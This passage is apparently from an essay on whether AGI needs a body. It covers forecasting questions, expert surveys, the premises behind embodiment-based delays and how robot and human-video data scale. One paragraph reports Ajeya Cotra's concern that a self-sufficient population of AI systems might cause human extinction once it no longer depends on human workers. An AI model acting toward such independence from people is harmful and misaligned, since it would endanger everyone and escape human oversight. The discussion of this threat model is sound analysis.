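Roboticists have begun to put "embodied" or "physical" in front of "AGI". *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) sets out five levels for robots, modelled on the levels of autonomous driving, from machines that do isolated tasks to robots that deeply understand physical laws and also understand people's emotions. *Physical AI* (2026) calls its goal "Physical AGI", a system that acts effectively across tasks, surroundings and bodies and learns new skills without being redesigned for each. Roboticists would hardly need the adjective if "AGI" already implied physical competence. The adjective also lets a forecaster give separate dates for AGI and physical AGI without arguing about what "AGI" means.

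### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has separate questions on the first "weakly general AI" and the first "general AI system", and only the second requires a physical task. In July 2026 the median forecasts were August 2028 for the first and October 2032 for the second. The four-year gap is not necessarily the delay that forecasters expect from physical work.

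A Metaculus user, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the weaker question. To meet its conditions, a single system must:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for conversation programs;
- score at least 90 per cent on a set of common-sense puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- do as well as the 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from images of the pages;
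- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

None of these is physical, although the game does require the system to act in a simulated world.

The conditions for the first general AI system appear in full in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market. A single system must:

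- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask it;
- answer at least 75 per cent of questions correctly in every subject of a large academic test, and 90 per cent on average;
- solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions written for people.

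The model car is the only physical requirement, and it is fairly undemanding because the system may use any actuators that suit the job, one demonstration is enough, and there is no limit on time or cost. A robot could build the model Ferrari and still be unable to do useful work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The four years are a poor measure of the delay from physical work, partly because the other conditions differ too. The harder question has a longer and more hostile Turing test and adds programming problems. AGI in this sense arrives when the last condition is met, so if that turned out to be hostile conversation, the model car requirement would add no time. Only the weaker question requires playing Montezuma's Revenge, so a system could in principle meet the conditions for general AI before any system met those for weakly general AI, because nobody had set it to play the game.

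The harder question could resolve without any robot assembling a model car. Its rules accept a demonstration, but also a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system could meet the conditions, or a majority vote of a three-person committee. The requirement for a unified system could also cause delay, since the system must be able, for example, to report its progress while it assembles the car. A company with an excellent chatbot and an excellent robot that ran on unrelated software would still have to integrate them.

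Even if the model car were the only difference between the two questions, subtracting one median from the other wouldn't reliably give the delay that forecasters expect. The difference between two medians generally isn't the median of the differences, and the two questions don't have exactly the same forecasters. Metaculus would have to ask each forecaster what delay they expect.

The gap has also changed for reasons that have little to do with robots. In late October 2025, the median for Anthony's question was October 2027 and the median for the first general AI system was June 2033, a gap of five years and eight months. By July 2026 the gap had shrunk by eighteen months, but ten of those months came from the median for Anthony's question moving later. An undated list on Metaculus, with about as many forecasters as in July, gives September 2027 and November 2030, just over three years apart.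 It puts the middle half of the probability for the first general AI system between March 2028 and October 2036, a range more than twice as wide as the gap.

### Every task and every occupation

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers with two questions that cover all physical work. One asks when there will be high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asks when machines could do the same for every occupation, and tells respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. In each survey, researchers have put the second date decades after the first, although it should not be later, since machines that could do every task could also do every occupation.

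*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the 2016 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 survey. AI Impacts ran a follow-up survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives its main results. Each date below is when the researchers' combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance.

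| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Both columns include plumbing and surgery, so the difference between them can't be the number of years that physical work adds. Much of it probably comes from how the surveys worded the question. In 2023, before respondents estimated when every occupation would be automated, they had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an existing job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. This would bring to mind jobs that are hard to automate, many of them manual, whereas "every task" is easy to picture as a list of things computers nearly do already. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the difference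 is so large, but thinks the definitions and wording may contribute.

The 2042 figure has other weaknesses. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and received 1,580 usable answers. It thinks the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the conferences it recruited from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when it published them.

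### Late dates for desk work

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, using a definition of AGI that excludes physical work. According to Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), a Korean article on whether AGI predictions can be scored, the definition requires a system to outdo a top-10-per-cent expert at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. When the panel answered in April and May 2026, the experts' median forecast for AGI was 2050.

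This definition requires no robots, yet the forecast is eight years later than the AI Impacts date for machines that can do every task, including physical ones, and about eighteen years later than the Metaculus date for a system that can build a model car. The groups contain different people and set different standards, which evidently affects the dates more than whether the definition includes a body, so these gaps don't show that adding physical work brings AGI closer.

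The panel's date also shows that people can forecast a late arrival for AGI even when its definition excludes physical work. Someone might, for instance, expect reliable expert judgement or lasting memory to take decades to engineer. But the figures don't include the panellists' reasons, and some may believe that even desk work depends on physical experience. If they are right, slow progress in robotics would delay AGI on this definition too.

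The panel may also be too pessimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had badly underestimated it and that AI experts had too, though by less. An error over 18 months isn't enough to work out how far to move a date in 2050, but it is some reason to move it earlier.

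Many of the shortest forecasts are also about digital work. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, saw a substantial chance that developers would build a system in 2027 that could fully automate AI research or even do all digital tasks, though he put full automation of AI research by then at somewhat under 50 per cent. A person could agree with him and also accept Brooks's view that humanoid robots won't match people at manual jobs for decades. Other forecasts are too vague for readers to tell whether they conflict with Brooks's view. Lee points out that the investor Nathan Benaich ends the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with the words "AGI 2027" and gives no definition, so it's unclear how anyone will score the prediction a year later.

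### An AI that can do without human labour

Some people who worry about AI are interested in a later end point than AGI on any of these definitions. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion in the magazine Asterisk, is a debate between Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy Lee about when "self-sufficient AI" will arrive. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the term for a population of AI systems that could keep growing if every human died. The systems would have to run the power plants, repair the machines, mine the quartz and make the chips. Cotra is interested in this point because she fears that AI might cause human extinction, and an AI could hardly kill everyone while it still depended on human workers.

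Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent. His forecast is later partly because he thinks that, once engineers have a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, manufacturing 100 million to a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair would take another ten to twenty years. A definition of AGI that includes physical work might require only one such robot, so a forecast of self-sufficient AI can be much later than a forecast of AGI even when both count physical work. Cotra's date is earlier partly because she thinks very capable AI might not need humanoid robots and could instead direct laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

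Cotra also asks about a weaker milestone, at which an AI has all the necessary knowledge but people supply some of the physical labour, wearing cameras and following instructions through earpieces. Timothy Lee thinks that an AI could in theory run a whole society this way "a decade or longer" before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. His figure is a better estimate of the delay from physical work than the Metaculus gap, because one person is comparing two milestones that differ mainly in whether people or robots do the physical work. It is still one journalist's guess, and it includes the time needed to make robots cheap and durable. Cotra suspects that the main limit on humanoids is their brains, not their bodies. If she is right, the delay should be shorter, because the intelligence that could direct the human workers would also improve the robots.

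The AI speaking through the earpieces could already be AGI under the definition in *Levels of AGI*, but it would not pass the coffee test, because a person would be making the coffee.

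## The extra premises that turn necessity into a delay

Cotra suggests that a sufficiently intelligent AI would improve its own robots. This challenges an assumption behind the argument that AGI is decades away because general intelligence needs a body and robots learn slowly. The argument needs five further premises, which people who make it seldom state.

The premises are easier to state with a name for what bodies are supposed to contribute. The embodied ingredient is whatever AGI has to get from bodies, according to the version of the claim in question. On the strong claim it is a working physical body. On the physical-experience claim it is what a system learns from large amounts of robot work, and on the weak claim it is what a system learns from simulated action or video. On the definitional claim it is skill at physical work. If AGI needs the embodied ingredient, the need causes a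 long delay only if:

1. Developers are not already far along in producing it.
2. Nothing cheaper can take its place.
3. Producing it takes D years at the level of effort one expects.
4. It is ready later than everything else AGI needs.
5. AI without a body cannot speed up the work much.

Some versions of the claim rule out substitutes for a body from the start. Otherwise, the extra premises are about engineering and money, and a person can believe that AGI needs a body while doubting all of them.

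### Combining the dates

As before, A is the year when everything else AGI needs is ready, and B is the year when the embodied ingredient is ready, D years from now. Even when the two lines of work run in parallel, engineers also need some time I to join the parts into one working system, so:

arrival = max(A, B) + I

The implied delay is then:

delay = max(0, B − A) + I

This example uses invented dates and sets the integration time to zero to keep the sums simple. Work on the embodied ingredient takes ten years at the current pace, but four in the case where the body is early.

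| Invented case | Everything else ready | Embodied ingredient ready | AGI arrives | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel work, body late | 2031 | 2036 | 2036 | 5 |
| Parallel work, body early | 2031 | 2030 | 2031 | 0 |
| Serial work | 2031 | 2041 | 2041 | 10 |
| Parallel work, and AI triples the pace of robotics from 2031 | 2031 | late 2032 | late 2032 | about 1.7 |

In the serial case, the ten years of robot work begin only in 2031, so the total delay is the sum of the durations. This would happen if robots could not learn what AGI needs until they had a nearly complete mind. But robotics companies and chatbot companies are working at the same time, so anyone who adds the durations has to explain why robotics work done before 2031 won't count toward the ten years.

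In the last row, five years of work remain in 2031, and AI gets through them three times as fast.

If integration took a year, it would add a year to every row, including the one where the body arrives early. It could take less time if, as Chalmers reports, brief extra training is enough to adapt text-only models to bodily action.

### How much work is left

People who argue that developers are nowhere near the embodied ingredient usually point to how clumsy robots are. But in 2024 Eric Jang, who left Google's robotics group to lead AI at the humanoid maker 1X Technologies, wrote that the hardware was ready and that the necessary ideas had appeared in research papers over the previous ten years. Many AI researchers still thought general-purpose robots were decades away, but he reminded them that ChatGPT had seemed to arrive overnight.

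Some later results fit his view. In 2025 Holson, the engineer whom Brooks quotes on teleoperation, published a set of manipulation tasks that he judged beyond existing robots. Binder writes in *The AI industrial explosion part 5* that the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them within a few months, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. These demonstrations show that robots can do the tasks, but not how often they fail. Holson has since published a harder set, which has not yet been completed.

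Dexterity may also be the wrong measure of progress. Under the physical-experience claim, AGI needs what a mind gains from acting on things, such as a grasp of cause and effect, but it may not need skilled hands. A toddler learns a great deal about objects years before it can tie a shoelace. Clumsy robots that push blocks around might already be gathering the right kind of experience, but nobody has a test for how much of it a system has. Robot dexterity is good evidence of progress toward AGI only under the definitional claim, which makes physical skill itself a requirement.

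A cheap substitute for real robot work doesn't have to match it, as long as it leaves little for real robots to do. In *SimEX* (2026), from Amazon's robotics researchers, a coding agent, which is an LLM that writes and runs its own programs, first experiments in a simulator and builds up a set of routines for controlling a robot. It then moves to the physical machine. On tasks that included folding towels, scanning barcodes and handling plates, the agents needed only ten minutes of real-robot interaction and no human demonstrations.

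These are particular skills, and learning them efficiently doesn't show that a simulator can supply everything a general mind would get from the world. The agents also started with what an LLM knows from text, which probably substituted for some experience of the world. But someone who expects decades of robot work has to explain why gains in efficiency this large won't extend to everything a body is supposed to contribute.

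The length of the job, D, is the amount of work left divided by the pace of work, and both are guesses. The amount depends partly on how much robot data would be enough, which is disputed. The pace depends on effort, which would probably rise if the body became the last missing part of AGI, because whoever supplied it first could expect an enormous reward. An estimate of D that assumes today's spending would then be too high.

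Extra resources don't shorten work in proportion, though. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents control of real two-armed robots, one agent to each robot, to improve the robots' skills by trial and error. The agents worked in parallel and copied successful methods from one another. Going from one robot to eight cut the time they needed to master pushing a T-shaped block into position from roughly five hours to two, and inserting pins into holes from more than an hour and a half to about forty minutes. With eight times as many robots, the agents were at most about two and a half times as fast.

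### Whether the body comes last

The best-known reason to expect the body to come last is Moravec's paradox, the observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers find formal reasoning easy and perception and movement hard. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written when he was a researcher at Epoch AI, gives an explanation for it:

1. The human genome holds a few hundred megabytes, while the connections in a brain would take about 100 terabytes to record. So evolution can't have stored people's knowledge in their genes, and must have improved the brain's design and its methods of learning.
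2. Leading AI systems already train with at least as much computing power as a brain uses by the age of thirty, and with far more data. Where people still do better, they must have better methods of learning.
3. Evolution has had the most time and the most reason to improve the methods behind skills that are ancient and matter for survival, such as seeing and moving. Mathematics and programming are recent.
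4. So AI should automate research, programming and much management before it automates the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

Erdil expects teachers and pharmacists to be easier to replace than plumbers because teaching and pharmacy work need little dexterity, so the list doesn't divide office work from work done in person. He calls the picture speculative.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* disputes the starting point, arguing that nobody has tested the paradox and that it may come from the tasks AI researchers choose to study. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and mostly avoid those that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to look like a paradox. Computer vision was a standard example until its performance improved sharply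 around 2012. The main ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s but needed suitable chips to work, and the same could happen in robotics without warning.

The objection weakens the case for treating the paradox as a law, but vision still came late, as Erdil would expect. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline a cat in a photograph until the 2010s. I take his argument as fair evidence that dexterous work will be among the last to be automated. It includes no estimate of how long the gap will last, and it is about jobs. Being able to do a surgeon's job is different from having learned enough from acting to be generally intelligent, so the argument supports the definitional claim more than the others.

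Whether the embodied ingredient comes last also depends on how long everything else takes. Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) gives a median of about twenty years for full automation of remote work, with a 30 per cent chance of it within ten. Erdil estimated that the world pays remote-capable workers about $20 trillion a year and asked when the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia would reach that level. It would take seven or eight years with steady exponential growth and centuries with straight-line growth. He chose a path in between, in which growth slows as revenue rises, because booming industries usually follow that pattern. Growth hadn't slowed by August 2026, when Fortune, in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, reported a rise of 106 per cent in a year.

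Erdil's forecast, twenty years from April 2025, is for 2045. If he is right, an embodied ingredient that took fifteen years from now would be ready first and would delay AGI only by the time needed to integrate it. People who think AGI is far off can sometimes use his essay, but it doesn't support the argument from bodies, because his forecast is for work that needs no robot.

Jang went further and expected "disembodied AGI and robotic AGI" at roughly the same time. In robotics, everything outside the machine is uncertain, and small errors build up quickly. A robot's motion sensor, for example, can hardly distinguish riding down in a lift from being hoisted up in a gantry. He argued that as language models began to deal with customers and order taxis, their developers would run into the same difficulties. They would have to search enormous logs, judge when a model is unsure, foresee the effects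 of an action, and improve from experience. If the problems are the same, engineers should solve them for both at about the same time.

Robots and chatbots can face the same kinds of problem and still have very different amounts of work left, and robots also need motors and sensors. Jang was building humanoids for a living, which gave him both inside knowledge and a reason for optimism. But his view is coherent, and the short argument overlooks the possibility that AGI needs a body but will arrive with almost no delay.

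### Whether AI without a body can speed up robotics

The claim that AGI is decades away because it needs a body depends heavily on AI doing little to speed up robotics. If AI tripled the pace of robotics once everything else was ready, a twenty-year delay would require sixty years of robotics work, at today's pace, to remain at that point. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* describes how fast robotics takes off as a key crux in disagreements about timelines.

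AI probably can't speed up every part of the work. If R is the years of work that remain, f is the share AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster AI makes that share, the work will take R × (1 − f + f/s) years. In the invented example, R is five and s is three. The work would take 1.7 years if AI could speed up all of it, but 3.3 years if AI could speed up only half. Even an infinitely fast AI would then leave 2.5 years. People tend to argue about s, or how clever the AI will be, but f matters more for long projects.

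Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that f is small. Researchers can check on a computer whether a new training method makes a better chatbot, but to check whether it makes a better robot, they have to run robots, which is slow and expensive. Testing new hardware is harder still, because simulations are a poor guide to how a touch-sensitive material will hold up under a month of intense use, and somebody has to manufacture each prototype. Very good AI would reduce the number of rounds of building and testing but couldn't eliminate them.

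The point about wear seems right to me, though it limits the speed-up less than it seems to. Testing a month of wear takes a month, but a laboratory can test a hundred materials at once, and a clever designer would need fewer rounds. Robots also slow research in more ordinary ways. *The Open Ant* (2026) reports that experiments on physical robots take substantially more money and time than simulations, and that the people who know how to run a laboratory's robots often graduate and leave soon after the experiments succeed. Better equipment can remove some of these delays. The Open Ant is a robot that AI researchers can build and maintain without training in robotics, and its learning experiments are designed to give results within an hour.

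Research has limits besides physical trials. When Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* put a scenario of greatly accelerated research to AI researchers, most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and those experiments run entirely on computers. Erdil also doubts that AI could cause an explosion of progress by thinking alone, because research needs computing power and real-world data. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster at some point in the following decade without matching growth in computing power. This supports the premise that AI won't speed up robotics much. But the same limits would also slow the rest of AGI, and the later the rest arrives, the less delay the body adds.

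#### What experiments show so far

In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them roboticists, split into two teams and tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, took about half as long as the team without it. A few months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved commands, but the model otherwise worked alone.

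On the four tasks that everyone had completed, such as connecting to the dog's sensors, the model averaged under ten minutes. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the other team 361. The model failed to make the dog fetch a ball. It could program the dog to get behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but the pushes were too poorly controlled to get it there. The human teams had also failed to program the dog to fetch, although they could do it with a hand controller after some practice. A colleague with more robotics experience did write a working program.

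The result closely fits the formula. Setup improved by a factor of about nineteen, but there was no visible gain on the part that required quick correction of physical errors. The test was small and run by the company that makes the model, and the people the model beat were not experts. None of the tasks involved low-level motor control.

In other experiments, thinking was the slow part. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes an AI system that taught itself to operate an air fryer with a robot arm. Its first success took 72 minutes of computation and three minutes of robot time. As the system turned its decisions into programs, later attempts needed much less computation. Xiao and colleagues also found that their robots stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model. With eight robots, each one was busy for a smaller share of the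 time, because the agents spent longer reading about one another's work. Faster models would shorten these delays, which suggests f is currently large.

It might not stay large, because once AI does the thinking quickly, the robots' own speed becomes the limit, and the three minutes don't get any shorter. In the same work by Xiao and colleagues, all three coding agents they tested solved the block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the movement of objects varied between trials. People also had to help the agents set up each task by showing them examples of success and failure and judging their attempts to build an automatic check.

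AI can also help with robotics before the other ingredients of AGI are ready. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) collects examples of robots that practise on their own, agents that write robot code and laboratories that run experiments by themselves. One reader of Binder's essay says that building an accurate simulator mostly takes programming and physics, where AI may be very useful well before AGI. In the invented example, if AI doubled the pace of robotics from 2028, the remaining eight years of work would take four. The embodied ingredient would then be ready in 2032, and the delay would be one year.

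AI might instead speed up software research and do little for robots. Everything else would then be ready in 2029, but the body would still take until 2036. The delay would grow from five years to seven, although AGI would arrive no later than before.

#### Whether AI could simply operate the robots

A reader of Inference Magazine objected to its essay's account of how AI would help. The reader argued that people can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot in hours, so AI that matched people could skip most of the research and operate the robots directly, making robotics no harder than teleoperation.

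Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, develops this idea in detail. He starts with the jobs an economy would need to build more of its own factories, power plants and robots, and sorts their tasks by what it would take to automate them. More than half of the tasks are unnecessary or could be done remotely. Another 6 per cent involve operating machines such as cars and cranes, where a person supplies only perception and control signals, and 8 per cent involve reading instruments and judging by eye. Only 33 per cent need movement and manual dexterity, and half of those are in factories, which engineers can redesign to suit machines.

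Binder guesses that if AGI existed today, it would fail at a few per cent of the tasks, mainly routing floppy cables and working by feel where it couldn't see. He concludes that robots are "probably not the bottleneck", though he separately expects a shortage of robot bodies to slow growth by several years.

Binder's argument is strong against the definitional claim. On that claim, an AI could have every mental ability in 2031 and lack only physical competence, and it would be excellent at operating and engineering robots. The argument is less effective against the physical-experience claim. Binder assumes AI that can do all remote work, and he thinks such AI must already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and the prediction of physical events. Defenders of the physical-experience claim deny that anyone could build such AI before robots had gathered the experience. They can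 add that people learn to steer a robot in hours because they have had a body all their lives.

There is also some commercial evidence against easy operation. If existing robots lacked only a good operator, many firms would probably pay people in low-wage countries to steer them remotely, and this seems to be rare. But network delays, clumsy controls and the price of the robots could also explain why it is rare, and only the price would be as much of a problem for an AI operator in the same building.

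The experiments with coding agents raise another problem for the physical-experience claim. The language models that programmed the robot dog and ran the pin-insertion research were already useful to robotics, though they were not built from large amounts of robot experience. An AI might therefore lack something essential to general intelligence and still do much of the research that supplies it. To argue for a long delay, a defender has to say that the research also needs the missing experience. The failure with the beach ball is some evidence that it does, though the speed of the earlier work is evidence against this.

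### What each version has to assume

| Premise | Strong necessity claim | Physical-experience claim | Weak necessity claim | Definitional claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are not already far along | Needed: existing robots joined to an LLM must not count as a body in the right sense | Needed: robots must still lack most of the necessary experience | Needed: existing video and simulators must not have supplied it already | Needed, and easy to defend while robots remain clumsy |
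| Nothing cheaper can take its place | Built into the claim for simulated bodies, but a cheap physical body might do | Partly built in: simulation cannot replace robot work, but might reduce it to very little | In conflict with the claim, which allows simulation and video; a long delay requires both to fall short | Needed only in part: the work must be physical, but the training need not be |
| It takes D years | Needed: time to build a body that is part of the system's thinking | Needed: time for robots to gather the experience | Needed: time to build good enough simulators or learn enough from video | Needed: time to make robots competent at the physical work included in the definition |
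| It is ready later than everything else | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed, and supported by Erdil's argument about old and new skills |
| AI without a body cannot speed it up much | Needed: such an AI must be a poor robot engineer, not just unintelligent by definition | Needed, and easier to defend if the missing experience is also what robotics research requires | Needed, and hard to defend because simulators are largely software | Needed, and hardest to defend because the AI could already have every mental ability |

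## How much robot data would be enough

The delay that robotics adds to a forecast depends on how much experience robots need. The best-known estimate comes from Ken Goldberg's *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), an editorial in the journal *Science Robotics*. Goldberg is a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. He reasons roughly as follows:

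1. Companies train large vision-language models, which handle both text and pictures, on so much material that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view it.
2. A general-purpose robot would need a dataset of about the same size, and it would have to combine video with the robot's motion commands.
3. The largest dataset of this kind that anyone had reported held about one year of data, and many robots and operators had taken a little under a year to collect it.
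4. At that rate, the robot would be ready in 100,000 years.

A year has 8,760 hours, so the target is 876 million hours, which is 100,000 times the size of the largest dataset.

Goldberg didn't intend the last step as a forecast. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. For now, he wants companies to combine machine learning with conventional engineering, so that robots can soon do narrow jobs and collect data as they work. He is writing about robots that can do many physical jobs, not about AGI, so his figure bears most directly on the definitional claim. It would apply to the physical-experience claim only if a general mind needed as much robot experience as a skilled robot does, and nobody has measured that.

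### What the 100,000 years assume

Goldberg's target is the amount of data that developers used for vision-language models, but he gives no reason to think that robots need the same amount. They could need less, because a robot that folds laundry needs little of what a language model has to learn about law, chemistry and French poetry. They could also need more, because some robots have to be more reliable than a chatbot. A chatbot that gets one answer in twenty wrong can still be worth paying for, but a robot that drops one glass in twenty is useless in a restaurant.

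People learn from far less data. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience by the age of twenty, and Goldberg's target is 7,500 times that. People may have better learning methods, which Erdil thinks evolution gave them, and machines might need much more data to compensate. In that case, robots would need less data whenever researchers improved their learning methods.

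Hours are also an awkward unit for comparing robot data with text. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 13 trillion words in 100,000 years. An hour of that reading covers 15,000 words, while an hour of robot data with video at 30 frames a second includes 108,000 images and a record of every motor's position. The robot data contains far more raw information, but most of the frames are nearly identical to the ones before them.

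Some hours of data are also more useful than others. Goldberg reports that Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. That is 22 times the size of the dataset in his comparison. He doesn't explain why he leaves Ambi's data out, but a likely reason is that sorting packages teaches a robot little about other jobs. If so, the variety of the data matters a great deal, and counting hours doesn't measure it.

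The estimate also leaves out what existing models have already learned. Robotics laboratories usually start from a network trained on those 100,000 years of internet text, images or video, so the robot doesn't have to learn from its own recordings what a cup looks like or what "put it on the shelf" means. It still has to learn how objects respond when it pushes and grips them, but that may take much less data than learning everything from scratch.

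### Training robots on recordings of people

Goldberg also considers learning from videos of people. He estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, more than a third of his target, and many of the videos show people cooking or folding laundry. He thinks they are unreliable for teaching robots because software can't recover the precise movements of fingers and objects from flat images, and he doesn't expect that to change in the foreseeable future. If human recordings did work, the target would be much easier to reach. About 150,000 people wearing cameras for all their waking hours would record the full 876 million hours in a year.

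Researchers have since had good results with imprecise movements. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, a project led by the chipmaker Nvidia, used 20,854 hours of first-person video from homes, shops, factories and other places. Software estimated the positions of the wrists and fingers in the video. They trained their model in three stages:

1. In pretraining, the model learned to predict how the hands in the human video would move next.
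2. In an alignment stage, it learned from 344 tabletop tasks that people and a robot had both performed in matching scenes. This stage used about 50 hours of recordings of people and 4 hours of recordings of the robot.
3. In post-training, it learned the particular tasks that Zheng and colleagues wanted to test, from demonstrations in which an operator steered the robot. Most tasks had 100 demonstrations, and rolling up a shirt had 20.

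The 4 hours are therefore not all the robot data that the system needed, because the third stage added more for every task.

To measure the effect of scale, Zheng and colleagues skipped the alignment stage and compared models that had learned from 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. They tested a robot with five-fingered hands on five tasks, including sorting cards and transferring liquid with a syringe. The average score, which gives credit for partly finishing a task, rose from 0.30 at 1,000 hours to 0.71 at 20,000. The model's error in predicting hand movements in videos it hadn't seen, known as its validation loss, fell according to this formula:

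loss = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(hours)

This relationship is log-linear, so every tenfold increase in hours lowers the error by the same amount. The fit has an R² of 0.9983, where 1 would mean every point lies exactly on the line, though this is less impressive with only five points. The formula can't be right as printed, because it gives a negative error beyond about 3,000 hours. It gives sensible values if the hours are in thousands, but the error would still reach zero at about three million hours, so the line would have to bend before that. Zheng and colleagues don't extend it beyond their data.

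The alignment stage mattered most when robot demonstrations were scarce. With one robot demonstration of folding a shirt and 100 recordings of people doing it, the fully trained model succeeded 88 per cent of the time. It unscrewed bottle caps 55 per cent of the time, with one robot demonstration for each type of bottle. Models that skipped either the large-scale pretraining or the alignment stage failed at both tasks.

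#### Whether an hour of human video can replace an hour of robot data

For some purposes, human recordings are more useful per hour than robot recordings. *HumanScale* (2026) reports that, after the same final training on robot demonstrations, models that had started with human video predicted a robot's actions better than models that had started with robot data. Their error fell log-linearly as the amount of human video increased from 100 to 5,000 hours. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and measured whether the robot completed its tasks. The study used RoboTwin, a simulated set of 50 tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot, and gave each model 50 robot demonstrations per task after pretraining.

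The simulated robot succeeded in 52.3 per cent of trials against unfamiliar backgrounds after training on 5,000 hours of human video, compared with 45.6 per cent after 5,000 hours of robot recordings. Even 1,000 hours of human video worked better than 5,000 hours of robot recordings. One reason is probably that human video is more varied, because people can wear a camera almost anywhere, while operators tend to steer robots in a few rooms.

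Ma and colleagues also tested variety directly by making small datasets in two ways from the same 5,000-hour collection. A 100-hour dataset covered either 62 tasks or all 2,288 in the collection. Success rose more steeply with hours when the number of tasks and scenes grew too, which they take as a reason to increase variety along with hours. However, both series end with the same 5,000 hours, so the steeper line must have started lower. On their fitted lines, 100 hours covering all the tasks gave a success rate roughly eight percentage points higher than 100 hours covering 62 tasks in tests with unfamiliar backgrounds. The experiment therefore also shows that a small dataset can do better than its size suggests if it is varied.

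Pretraining on human video also reduced the number of robot demonstrations needed. In the tests with unfamiliar backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video and 5 robot demonstrations per task beat a model trained on 50 demonstrations and no human video.

The recordings have to include some information about movement, which supports part of Goldberg's objection. When Ma and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 hours of video alone, it succeeded in about 13 per cent of trials with unfamiliar backgrounds. Adding the hand movements for half of the footage raised the rate to 34.8 per cent. By contrast, *Ego4WAM* (2026) reports that 15,000 hours of plain video improved later robot learning. The movement data doesn't need to be very precise, though. About 41,000 of the 50,000 hours in Ma and colleagues' full collection are internet videos with wrist positions estimated by software,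 which is the kind of data Goldberg expected to be unreliable.

Precision could still matter for what a model learns about objects. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) trained models to generate the next frames of a first-person video, given a record of how the person's body moved. They increased the training data from 300 to 30,000 hours and scored how well the generated hands and objects overlapped with the real ones. The hand scores approached a plateau well below the best score the method allows, and the object scores stayed much lower. In one example, the model places the hands almost exactly right, but the sheet of paper they are folding has the wrong shape throughout.

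People who think AGI needs a body often say that a machine must learn the effects of actions, and 100 times as much video helped least with this. But that doesn't show that robot data would do better, since Dong and colleagues didn't test robot data at that scale. They attribute the smaller gain to the training method, which puts little weight on small, partly hidden objects because most of each frame is background. Only one of the changes they tried raised the level at which the object scores settled. It directed more of the training towards the objects that people were handling, but part of the gap remained.

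### What another tenfold increase would buy

Ma and colleagues found that success on RoboTwin followed a simple formula:

success = a + b × log₁₀(hours)

Here b is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase in human video adds. They tested two models. The simpler one chooses its actions from the current camera image, and they trained it on 100 to 10,000 hours of human video. The other first generates a video of what should happen next and then works out the actions that would produce it, and they trained it on 100 to 50,000 hours.

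The paper gives the value of b for the simpler model. For the video-generating model, the success rates at 100 and 50,000 hours give an approximate value. The last column below extends that line by one more tenfold increase in data.

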